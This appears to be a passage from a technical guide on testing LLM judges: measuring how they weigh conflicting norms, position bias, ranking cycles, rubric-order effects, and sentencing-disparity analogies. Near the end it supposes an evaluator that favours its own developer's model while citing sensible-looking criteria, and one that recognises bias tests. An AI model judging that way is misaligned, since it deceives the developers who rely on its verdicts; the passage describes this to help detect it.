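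Exceptions can produce the wrong result in cases their author didn't foresee. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) analyses a rule that tells an assistive agent to call emergency services when it finds a person on the floor, unless the person does not assent. An unconscious person can't assent, so the exception forbids the call when it is most needed. The exception also conflicts with a fire rule. If a smoke alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall, the fire rule requires a call and the exception forbids it.

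Formal checking tools caught both faults because the rules were in a precise notation. A developer who writes exceptions in plain language has to find such faults with test cases, and should rerun the old cases after adding each exception.

### Leaving the balance to the evaluator

Case-by-case balancing can handle conflicts that nobody foresaw. But *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that when the judge combines the criteria itself, the final score is harder to trace to any of them. A developer can give some guidance without setting numerical weights. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo suggests collecting examples of principles that contradict each other, so that people can teach a model which principles to treat as higher law.

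Without guidance, evaluators often pick a winner and don't mention the priority they relied on. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) call this "silent value completion" in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. They had OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol compare 200 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Within each pair, each answer was better than the other on at least one criterion. When the prompt allowed a winner only if one answer was better on some criterion and worse on none, the model named no winner in any of the 400 judgements. When the prompt left the trade-offs open, it named a winner in 176, and in 119 of those it stated no premise that would justify the choice. The two prompts also used different output formats, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

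Six smaller open models did worse, naming winners in 9 to 81 percent of 1,345 conflicts even though Pan and colleagues gave them the correct result on each criterion and the same strict rule. Whenever one of these models chose the same answer in both orders, that answer had won more criteria, although the prompt banned majority voting.

A clear rule also helps only if the evaluator detects the conflict. On another dataset, Pan and colleagues used pairs of answers in which four people all saw the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements despite the strict rule, because it rated one answer at least as good as the other on every criterion.

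Pan and colleagues propose a compromise between fixed weights and free balancing. The developer states a range of acceptable weights, and the evaluator names a winner only if the same answer wins under every weighting in the range. Suppose that A is one point better on accuracy and on clarity, B is one point better on caution, and the three weights add up to 1. A's lead is then

$$w_{\text{accuracy}}+w_{\text{clarity}}-w_{\text{caution}}=1-2w_{\text{caution}}$$

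If the developer allows caution a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, A leads by at least 0.2 and wins. If the range is 0.3 to 0.6, A's lead runs from 0.4 to −0.2, so the guideline doesn't settle the case. The evaluator should then return it as undecided, unless the developer narrows the range.

Narrowing the range of weights decides more cases, but less reliably. Pan and colleagues tested this on 30,425 comparisons in which people had rated four criteria and also chosen an overall winner. Restricting the weights decided 756 cases the strict rule had left open. Those decisions contradicted the person's overall choice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for the cases the strict rule could decide.

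### Measuring how a judge settles conflicts

If an evaluator balances norms itself, a developer can infer its priorities from its verdicts. Buyl and colleagues devised a set of measures for this. They first determine, for each principle separately, which of two answers follows it better, or whether it favours neither. Every pair of answers then falls into one of three groups:

- consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other
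- conflict: at least one principle favours each answer
- indifference: no principle favours either answer

They then compare these results with the judge's overall choice. A judge's arbitrariness is the share of consensus cases in which it chooses the answer that the principles oppose. The supremacy of one principle over another is the share of conflicts between them in which the judge chooses the answer favored by the first principle. Both measures exclude cases in which the judge has no preference.

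Suppose caution and accuracy conflict in 100 cases and an evaluator sides with caution in 80 of them. Caution then has a supremacy of 0.8 over accuracy, and accuracy has a supremacy of 0.2 over caution.

To turn many such figures into one scale, Buyl and colleagues borrow the idea behind chess ratings, which predict a player's chance of winning from the gap between two ratings. They give each norm a priority weight $w$, chosen so that

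$$P(\text{caution wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_{\text{caution}}-w_{\text{accuracy}})}}$$

comes as close as possible to the observed results. With only two norms the fit is exact, and caution's lead is

$$w_{\text{caution}}-w_{\text{accuracy}}=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}=\ln 4\approx1.39$$

These weights describe the odds of winning a conflict, unlike the weights in a rubric, and only the differences between them are meaningful. A norm that wins every conflict would need an infinite weight, so Buyl and colleagues place it at the top of the ranking and a norm that always loses at the bottom.

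A third norm lets a developer test the weights. If accuracy beats clarity in 75 of 100 conflicts, its lead is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Caution should then lead clarity by $\ln 12$, or about 2.48, and win 92 of 100 conflicts between them. If caution wins only 60, no single set of weights fits the evaluator, whose priorities probably vary with the kind of case.

The estimate is also more precise when it is based on more conflicts. A norm that wins 80 of 100 conflicts could have a true win rate anywhere from about 71 to 87 percent, which puts its lead between 0.9 and 1.9 in log-odds. A norm that wins 8 of 10 has the same estimated lead, but its true win rate could still be 50 percent.

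The last measure, discrepancy, is roughly the share of norm pairs that two judges rank in opposite orders. If one judge ranks caution first, accuracy second and clarity third, and another swaps caution and accuracy, they disagree about one of the three pairs, a discrepancy of 33 percent. Identical rankings give 0 percent, reversed rankings give 100 percent, and two random rankings give about 50 percent on average.

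### What Buyl and colleagues found

Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles, including being helpful, avoiding harm, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech, from Collective Constitutional AI, a project to draw a model's principles from the public. GPT-4o judged pairs of answers under each principle. The pairs came from the test portions of two safety datasets with human preferences, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2,354 pairs) and PKU-SafeRLHF (16,422 pairs). GPT-4o judged every pair in both orders, and the team dropped the few results that depended on the order.

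The principles conflicted in roughly 15 to 20 percent of answer pairs. In the rest, they either agreed or were all neutral. Each principle on its own was neutral in more than half of the pairs.

The table gives arbitrariness and discrepancy as percentages. Discrepancy is relative to the general preferences of the people who labelled each dataset. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

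| Judge | Arbitrariness, HH | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, HH | Discrepancy, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, general preference | 28.9 | 14.4 | 0 | 0 |
| People, asked about helpfulness | – | 20.0 | – | 25.6 |
| People, asked about safety | – | 14.0 | – | 32.1 |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9 | 13.1 | 20.5 | 16.1 |
| Most downloaded reward model | 21.0 | 18.3 | 28.4 | 36.3 |
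| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1 | 48.2 | 69.0 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3 | 50.3 | 71.2 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B before RLHF | 8.0 | 58.7 | 39.1 | 42.3 |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1 | 60.1 | 43.9 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 52.8 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.9 | 35.1 | 25.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 22.2 |

When principles conflicted in the HH-RLHF data, people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle took priority every time. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom, as one might expect in data about harmlessness.

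The two reward models the team trained on these labels came closest to people's priorities. The language models trained with those reward models came no closer than before, and Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to pass human priorities on to a model. But they measured this by asking the models to judge answers, whereas the training had taught them to write them. The training may have changed what the models write in ways this test misses.

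DeepSeek-V3's ranking was close to people's on PKU-SafeRLHF, but no closer than a random ranking on HH-RLHF. Buyl and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3 favours helpfulness, as PKU's labellers did in their general preferences. An evaluator may therefore match people's priorities on one kind of case but not on another, so a developer should test it on the cases it will judge.

### Why a judge may go against the consensus

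Calling a departure from the consensus "arbitrary" assumes that the list of principles is complete. If the list contains only accuracy and clarity, and both favour answer A, then a pharmacist's preference for B counts as arbitrary even if she has a good reason for it. Once the developer adds caution, which favours B, her choice reflects a conflict between principles. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in OpenAI's published rules for its models. When all five OpenAI models in the study broke the rules in the same scenario, the rules were often at fault.

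Some departures may just reflect careless or unstable labelling. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent labellers from a dataset, and the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6 percent of prompts.

The reward models help separate these explanations. Random slips should largely average out in training, so a reward model should follow the consensus more often than the people whose labels trained it. On HH-RLHF, the Llama-3 reward model's arbitrariness was 21.8 percent, compared with 28.9 percent for people, which suggests that some of the human figure was noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the two were nearly equal. Much of the remaining arbitrariness is probably systematic, although reward models make mistakes of their own.

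A systematic departure could come from a missing norm or from how GPT-4o interprets the existing ones. If GPT-4o misjudges which answer avoids harm, a person who judges it correctly will look arbitrary. GPT-4o's own arbitrariness is under 1 percent partly because it supplied both the consensus and the overall choice. A developer who uses these measures should have a different model, or people, judge the separate norms.

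A developer can look for a missing norm by reading the departures and writing a principle that would explain them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes a prompt for a related task, in which a model is given the comparisons that a principle gets wrong and told to revise the principle to correct them without changing the results it gets right. The developer should then test any new principle on cases that didn't suggest it.

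Supremacy also needs to be read carefully, because several norms often favour the same reply. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user wants to use online dating to find a rich man for his money. Five principles, including free speech, favoured the reply that the labeller chose, and two favoured the other. That one choice counts as ten pairwise wins, including one for free speech over avoiding professional advice, though free speech probably had nothing to do with the choice.

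### Finding an evaluator's unstated ranking

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) observes that if an evaluator keeps favoring one norm, it is treating that norm as a higher priority, even if its official principles are unranked. Buyl and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current evaluators, but the same approach can be used to test newer ones.

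*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar approach to 21 more recent judges and 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge chose an overall winner and separately compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and empathy. A regression then estimated how much each attribute contributed to that judge's overall choices. Because each judge assessed the attributes itself, the results don't depend on one model's interpretation of them. A regression also handles overlapping norms better than counting wins does, although it can't separate attributes that always occur together.

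Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9 percent of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of home-workout answers, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on the winner. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view found the first more insightful. The fitted weights were stable within each judge but differed between judges. Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness, and Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness.

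Different priorities don't explain every disagreement. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2 percent of the time. The regression also assumes that each attribute has the same weight in every case, which may not be true of a judge that adapts to the question.

Measuring how an evaluator ranks norms is more reliable than asking it. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang et al., 2025) compared two models' stated rankings of 16 values with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but first in their choices. These models are now old, and they were choosing actions rather than grading answers. But *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026)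 found that the priorities of ten models still shifted between abstract questions and concrete conflicts, mostly in the same direction.

A developer could test the dose evaluator on a few hundred pairs of answers in which one is more accurate and the other more cautious, as judged by a pharmacist or a second model. If the guideline puts accuracy first for routine questions but the evaluator chooses the more cautious answer in 80 of 100 such cases, it is ranking caution above accuracy in practice.

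Rewording the prompt may not correct this. When Cao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B a rubric of the six most important attributes, it agreed with reference labels more often, but its fitted weights moved further from the ones that best predicted those labels. A more direct fix is to keep the evaluator's judgements on each norm but combine them outside the model with new weights. Across the 21 judges, reweighting raised average agreement with the reference labels from 66.5 to 72.0 percent. With only 256 labels from each data source, it beat fine-tuning on all four judges used to compare the two methods. The new weights reflect the priorities of whoever supplied the labels, so a developer who wants a pharmacist's balance between accuracy and caution needs labels from pharmacists.

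## Testing whether like cases are judged alike

An evaluator that chooses its own norms might put accuracy first for one user and caution first for the next, with nothing in the two cases to justify the change. A developer can look for this without knowing the right verdict in any case, by comparing the evaluator's verdicts with one another. There are four comparisons to make:

- repeated runs: the evaluator judges the same answers in the same order again, so any change comes from chance in how the model generates text
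- swapped order: the evaluator sees the same two answers with their places exchanged, so a change can also come from a preference for the first or second place
- different pairs under one question: the evaluator compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, and the three verdicts may not fit any ranking
- different evaluators: a second model, or a newer version of the same one, judges the same cases

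A good result on one of these tests is little evidence of a good result on the others. A judge that always picked the first answer, for example, would be perfectly consistent across repeated runs but useless. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges, running each case three to five times and in both orders. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself across repeated runs on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with expert preferences, but it changed its verdict on 18.9 percent of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped.

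Models released in early 2026 did better, though not uniformly. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on 3.5 percent of swapped pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 on 3.8 percent and GPT-5.4 on 11.4 percent. These runs used a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. Earlier studies that Norman and colleagues cite found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at a temperature of zero, but as little as 70 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. A developer should therefore test at the temperature the evaluator will use.

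### How changing criteria produce a cycle

Take a new third answer to the paracetamol question. Answer C copies out most of the packet leaflet, with every warning included and the doses buried in the middle. Suppose the three answers deserve these scores out of 10:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (precise and blunt) | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| B (vague, refers to a pharmacist) | 4 | 6 | 5 |
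| C (the leaflet) | 7 | 1 | 9 |

Now suppose the evaluator judges each pair by the norm on which the two answers differ most. A and B differ most on accuracy, so A beats B. B and C differ most on clarity, so B beats C. C and A differ most on caution, so C beats A, which makes the ranking circular.

Each verdict is defensible, as in the earlier dose timetable example, but here the evaluator has followed the same instruction throughout. If all three norms had equal weight, the totals would be 18 for A, 17 for C and 15 for B.

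*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of preferences between long answers, found cycles in 4.7 percent of its tests for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. Changing criteria are only one possible cause. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are common when the options are nearly equal, because a little noise can then reverse a verdict.

A developer can count cycles from each answer's number of wins. If $n$ answers have all met one another, with no ties, and answer $i$ has $s_i$ wins, the number of three-answer cycles is

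$$T=\binom{n}{3}-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{s_i}{2}$$

Six answers form 20 groups of three. If the answers have 5, 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins, the sum is $10+6+1+1+1+0=19$, which leaves one cycle, among the three answers with two wins each. Six answers can produce at most eight cycles.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend reporting this count of cycles alongside a measure of how much the final ranking changes between runs. An evaluator that drew a random ranking on each run and judged every pair to match it would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would be unrelated from one run to the next. The team had three models rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. The Llama model had the fewest cycles, while the Qwen model's rankings were the most stable between runs.

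### What SAGE measures

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the evaluator judges all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they are much closer in quality. The hard set resembles reinforcement learning, where an evaluator compares several attempts by the same model.

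Let $y_{ij}$ be the verdict when answer $i$ comes first and answer $j$ second: 1 if the evaluator prefers $i$, −1 if it prefers $j$ and 0 for a tie. A consistent evaluator gives opposite values when the answers swap places. Intra-pair instability, or IPI, is the share of pairs for which it doesn't:

$$\text{IPI}=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{1}[y_{ij}\neq -y_{ji}]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The other measure, weak total order violation or TOV, is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. Each pair contributes two verdicts, one for each order.

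Here are two evaluators judging three answers:

| Pair | Evaluator 1, either order | Evaluator 2, first-named answer first | Evaluator 2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | A |
| B and C | B | B | B |
| C and A | C | C | A |

Evaluator 1 gives the same verdict on each pair in either order, so its IPI is 0. But its verdicts form a cycle, and breaking it requires changing both verdicts on one pair, so its TOV is 2. Evaluator 2 picks whichever of C and A comes first. That makes one pair in three unstable, so its IPI is 1/3. Changing one verdict produces the ranking A, B, C, so its TOV is 1.

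The example shows that the measures overlap. No ranking can agree with both verdicts on an unstable pair, so every such pair adds at least 1 to TOV. With 15 pairs per question, TOV is at least 15 times IPI. Anything above that minimum comes from cycles or other contradictions between pairs.

### Results on close answers

| Judge | IPI, easy set | IPI, hard set | Floor for TOV, hard set | TOV, hard set |
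|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 3.75 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 6.54 | 6.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 8.60 | 8.87 |
| People | 0.145 | 0.332 | 4.98 | 6.52 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the 13 general models, but it still gave contradictory judgments on a quarter of the hard pairs. GPT-5-Chat did so on 44 percent. Order swaps account for the floor, which makes up nearly all of the models' TOV on the hard set.

 

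Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap rarely contradicted one another. Feng and colleagues present TOV as a measure of logical consistency across a whole set of preferences, but on this evidence it mostly detects the same problems as IPI.

The human figures are not a fair benchmark for the models. Twenty graduate students judged a sample of 50 questions, and Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people so that nobody could answer from memory. The human IPI of 0.332 therefore includes disagreement between people, while a model's IPI measures only its own inconsistency. One careful person judging both orders might do better.

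All these models are more than a year old. The lower swap rates that Norman and colleagues found for 2026 models suggest progress, but MT-Bench mostly compares answers from different models, so it is closer to SAGE's easy set. A developer who plans to use a current model to judge close answers still has to test it on such answers.

### Whether a locked rubric helps

Feng and colleagues suspected that evaluators were changing their criteria from pair to pair, which they call "situational preference". To test this, they had the evaluator write one rubric for each question and use it for all 15 pairs. On the hard set, IPI fell by 16.1 percent and TOV by 11.0 percent. These reductions are relative, so most of the instability would remain. For example, an IPI of 0.40 would fall to about 0.34.

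The result supports the explanation less than it appears to. Suppose an evaluator starts with typical hard-set scores, an IPI of 0.40 and a TOV of 6.3. The floor for TOV is then 6.0, which leaves 0.3 for contradictions between pairs. After the two reductions, the floor is about 5.0 and TOV is about 5.6, so the remainder grows to about 0.6. On these figures, the whole improvement came from fewer reversals when answers swapped places. If shifting criteria had been causing cycles, locking the rubric should have shrunk the remainder.

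Extra reasoning might also explain part of the gain, since writing a rubric makes the model think about the question before it judges. Feng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b became somewhat more consistent as they raised its reasoning setting from low to high. When they told models to give a verdict with no explanation, most became less consistent on the easy set. On the hard set, Qwen3-30B got 52 percent worse, while some of the strongest models held steady or improved.

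The cleanest control would have the evaluator write a fresh rubric for every pair, at the same length and from the question alone. It would then write as much before judging as the locked version does, so only the locking would differ. A developer can run this comparison cheaply. Locking may reduce accuracy somewhat, because criteria written after the evaluator had seen the answers matched human labels more often in the OpenRS tests.

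### The order of criteria and score levels

Even a locked rubric lists its parts in an arbitrary order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models that scored one text at a time on a five-point scale. They rearranged the descriptions of the five score levels, so that the description of a 5 might come before that of a 1. Some models favoured whichever level was listed first, and others favoured whichever was listed last.

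Rearranging the levels also affected rankings. For each prompt with four candidate answers, Xu and colleagues compared the ranking from the usual order of levels with the ranking from scores averaged over ten orders. The top answer changed on 15 to 41 percent of prompts, depending on the model and dataset. Some of those changes may only have broken ties. A model given one fixed order at a temperature of zero produces nearly the same whole-number score every time, so two of the four answers can easily tie, and averaging over several orders will separate them.

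In a separate experiment, the models scored several criteria at once, and the team shuffled the order of the criteria. The order had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 tests, each covering one model and one criterion. The largest shift in a criterion's average score was 0.80 points on the five-point scale. A shift that large could easily decide the paracetamol case. If caution scores higher when it comes first, a developer who lists it first gives it extra influence without meaning to.

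Telling the models to ignore the order made almost no difference, but averaging over different orders improved agreement with human scores. Three orders gave 70 percent of the improvement that ten orders gave, while reading the same order ten times gave only 8 percent.

### How far apart American judges were

Researchers have long studied similar differences between human judges in criminal sentencing. Until 1987, US federal judges could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, and higher courts hardly ever reviewed the choice. In a 1974 study, 50 judges received identical case files. For one defendant, their proposed sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine.

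Congress responded by creating a commission to write the Sentencing Guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. They set out a grid of 258 boxes, arranged by the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record. Each box gave a narrow range of sentences, and judges could depart from it only in limited circumstances.

In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) measured the effect on real cases. Many courts assign cases to judges at random, so over time the judges in one office should receive similar caseloads, and a lasting difference in their average sentences reflects the judges rather than the cases. The study covered 77,201 cases in 26 offices. The expected gap between two judges in the same office fell from 17 percent of the average sentence (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to 11 percent (3.9 months) in 1988–93. Congress also introduced many mandatory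 minimum sentences in this period, so the Guidelines may not account for the whole decline.

Anderson and colleagues first had to remove the effect of chance from these figures. The raw averages for 1986–87 differed by about 31 percent between two judges. But when they simulated offices whose judges all had the same tendencies, the averages still differed by about 24 percent, because each judge had heard a limited number of cases. A developer who compares evaluators on different samples of traffic will have the same problem, but can avoid most of it by giving every evaluator the same cases.

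In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the Guidelines advisory. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, studied 270,334 cases from 163 courthouses where tests supported random assignment of cases to judges. The table gives the extra months a defendant received from a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average, or harsher than roughly five judges in six.

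| Period | All prison sentences | No mandatory minimum charged |
|---|---|---|
| October 2000 to April 2003 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| May 2003 to January 2005, with stricter review of departures | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| January 2005 to November 2007, after *Booker* | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| December 2007 to September 2009, after two more rulings widened discretion | 5.3 | 3.3 |

Yang concludes that differences between judges doubled after *Booker* made the Guidelines advisory. They did double compared with the first period, but half of the rise came before *Booker*, while appeal courts were reviewing departures more strictly. Where prosecutors charged no mandatory minimum, judges differed about as much at the end of the study period as they had just before the ruling. Yang also identifies prosecutors as a prominent source of the differences, because they decide when to charge an offence that carries a minimum. Anyone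 testing an AI evaluator should likewise test whatever sorts the cases before they reach it.

Large gaps between judges' sentences persisted in some courthouses. In *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that collects court records, compared 873 judges who sentenced 301,326 defendants between 2016 and 2020. It found that the judges' median sentences were identical in seven of 159 courthouses and differed by more than 60 months in five. Some of that spread is chance, and courthouses with more judges tend to have a wider range.

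### Equal treatment of unlike cases

Judges can agree closely and still be unjust. Anderson and colleagues define disparity as variation that comes from who decides the case, and treat whether sentences reflect relevant differences between offenders as a separate question. They acknowledge that the Guidelines may have produced "unwarranted uniformity".

Federal law, for example, once treated a gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder. If every judge applied this "100-to-1 ratio" faithfully, there would be no disparity in Anderson and colleagues' sense, however unreasonable the ratio was. In *Kimbrough* (2007), the Supreme Court let judges depart from the Guidelines when they disagreed with the ratio. If some judges did so, disparity could have increased even as individual sentences became fairer. In a 2010 survey, 75 percent of federal trial judges said the advisory system best served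 the purposes of sentencing, and 3 percent preferred the mandatory one.

The same objection applies to SAGE. An evaluator that always chose the longer answer would score a perfect 0 on both measures, as long as no two answers had the same length. More consistent models do tend to be more accurate. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between IPI and the error rate on a benchmark with known answers was 0.89. But a correlation across a group of general-purpose models can't rule out a consistent bias in one of them.

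A developer can use contrast cases to check whether an evaluator treats unlike cases alike. In these, one relevant fact changes and the verdict should change with it. For a healthy adult who asks about the maximum dose of paracetamol, a pharmacist might prefer answer A. If the user adds that they have liver disease, the pharmacist should prefer answer B. An evaluator that picks A both times has made an error that swapping the order of the answers or repeating the evaluation would not reveal.

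### A consistency test for an evaluator

A reasonable first test uses 200 questions from the traffic the evaluator will handle, with four answers to each. Half the questions should have answers that clearly differ in quality, and the other half should have answers of similar quality, such as four attempts by the model being trained. The two halves should be scored separately, because inconsistency in SAGE roughly tripled when answers were similar in quality, and an average would hide such a difference.

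Four answers per question make six pairs, so judging every pair in both orders takes 2,400 verdicts. Judging one pair per question four more times in each order adds 1,600. The total cost is $200 at the $0.05 per verdict assumed earlier for delegation. This excludes the contrast cases, which a person who knows the subject should write.

The developer should keep the exact model version, the guideline, the temperature and the text of the answers the same between runs, except for the one thing being tested. Caching must be off, because reusing stored outputs would make repeated runs look identical. The developer should also save the evaluator's criteria and weights with every verdict.

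| What changes | What to report |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Share of repeated runs that disagree |
| The order of the answers | Share of pairs with a different verdict |
| The order of criteria and score levels, in three random arrangements | Share of questions with a different top answer |
| The pair, under one question | Share of three-answer groups that form a cycle |
| The evaluator | Agreement, corrected for chance |
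| One relevant fact in the case | Share of verdicts that change as they should |

Repeated runs are needed to interpret the swap result, because chance alone will reverse some verdicts. Let $p$ be the probability that the evaluator prefers A when A comes first, and $q$ the probability that it prefers A when A comes second. If there are no ties, the disagreement rate between orders exceeds the average rate within each order by exactly

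$$[p(1-q)+q(1-p)]-[p(1-p)+q(1-q)]=(p-q)^2$$

If $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.5, runs in different orders disagree 50 percent of the time and runs in the same order disagree 34 percent of the time, so position accounts for only 16 points of the disagreement. Averaging several runs reduces the disagreement due to chance, and judging both orders addresses the part due to position.

The cycle rate also needs a baseline. An evaluator that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all three-answer groups, so a rate of 20 percent is close to that of an evaluator with no ranking. The developer should count cycles under three conditions: criteria written for each pair, one locked rubric per question, and a fresh rubric written for each pair from the question alone. If only the locked rubric lowers the rate, changes in criteria between pairs probably caused the extra cycles.

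Agreement between evaluators needs correcting because two of them can agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa does this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Suppose two evaluators each accept 90 percent of posts and agree on 85 percent. If they had decided independently, they would have agreed on $0.9^2+0.1^2$, or 82 percent. Kappa is therefore only 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

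Every rate should come with a margin of error. The six pairs under one question share answers, so they aren't independent evidence. The developer should resample whole questions, not single pairs, when calculating the margin. The saved criteria for pairs that form a cycle are also worth comparing. If accuracy decided one pair and caution the next, the developer needs to state in the guideline which comes first. If the criteria stayed the same, the evaluator is applying them unevenly, and a new ranking of norms won't help.

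## Testing whether criteria are chosen to fit a verdict

An evaluator can pass every consistency test and still engage in criterion shopping, which means choosing criteria to suit an answer it already favours. Suppose an evaluator always prefers answers from its own developer's model. It judges by accuracy if that model wrote the blunt paracetamol answer A, and by caution if the model wrote the vague answer B. The verdict stays the same on every run and in either order, and there are no cycles, because the evaluator is ranking answers by author. Anyone who sees only one case would also find the criteria sensible.

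Choosing criteria inconsistently is a different fault from choosing them to fit a verdict. Averaging over several runs reduces random variation in the choice of criteria, but it doesn't reduce bias toward a verdict, because that bias is in the same direction in every run.

An evaluator is shopping for criteria, whether or not it intends to deceive, if it would have used different ones had it favoured the other answer, with everything relevant to the case unchanged. A developer can test for this without knowing what goes on inside the model.

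### Why a wide choice makes shopping easy

Suppose five criteria could reasonably apply to a pair of answers, and each is equally likely to favour either answer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them supports answer A is

$$1-\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^5=\frac{31}{32}\approx 97\%$$

The same is true of answer B. In 30 of the 32 possible patterns, or 94 percent, an evaluator could justify whichever answer it liked. How much freedom it has depends on what it may do with the five criteria:

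| What the evaluator may do | Chance that it can justify a given answer |
|---|---|
| Pick any one criterion, or use all five with any weights | 97% |
| Pick any three and go by the majority | 81% |
| Use all five with equal weights | 50% |

In the last row, the evaluator has no choice left, and 50 percent is just the chance that the criteria favour that answer.

Real criteria overlap, so five of them offer less choice than five independent ones. One answer is also usually better than the other. But if each criterion independently had a 20 percent chance of favouring the weaker answer, at least one of five would do so 67 percent of the time, and at least one of 20 would do so 99 percent of the time. An evaluator that writes its own criteria isn't limited to a fixed number, so it can nearly always find one that favours a bad answer.

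### Hiring a police chief

In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen studied criterion shopping in people. They asked people to assess an applicant for police chief. Some read about a streetwise applicant who was tough and knew rough neighbourhoods but lacked formal education. Others read about an educated applicant who lacked street experience. Each applicant had a man's name for some readers and a woman's name for others. The readers rated the applicant's strengths and how important each quality was for success in the job.

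Readers rated a quality as more important for the job when the male applicant had it, but they didn't do this for the female applicant. They still didn't think the man was tougher or better educated than a woman with the same file. The readers who shifted their criteria also tended to consider themselves more objective.

A second experiment used a job stereotyped as female, professor of women's studies, and participants shifted their criteria in favour of women. In a third, Uhlmann and Cohen had some people commit to the importance of each hiring criterion before they learned the applicant's sex. This eliminated the discrimination. The result suggests that the freedom to redefine merit was part of how the bias worked, because committing to criteria early should have made little difference if people had simply disliked the idea of a female police chief and decided accordingly.

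*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports a similar pattern in six studies of hiring and college admissions. In one, people filled a construction company job for which one leading applicant had more education and the other had more experience. They inflated the value of whichever qualification their preferred candidate had. The studies covered sex and race, and included cases where people favoured a group they didn't belong to. Norton and colleagues argue that this reasoning lets people use a candidate's sex or race while appearing unbiased, even to themselves.

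The police-chief result has not replicated well. In *Creative Destruction in Science*, Tierney and colleagues (2020) repeated the first 2005 experiment in a much larger study, combined with a 2007 experiment by the same two psychologists. Across all participants, the applicant's sex had no effect on the hiring criteria. Male evaluators slightly preferred the woman, and people who considered themselves highly objective built criteria that favoured her, the reverse of the original finding. Of 194 researchers who forecast the outcome, 184 had expected the men to discriminate against her.

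This may be because attitudes changed over 15 years, or because the original small samples were misleading. People may also have learned what such experiments are for, since participants who had taken part in a similar study before were more likely to favour the woman. An AI evaluator may recognise bias tests too, because its training data could include published descriptions of them.

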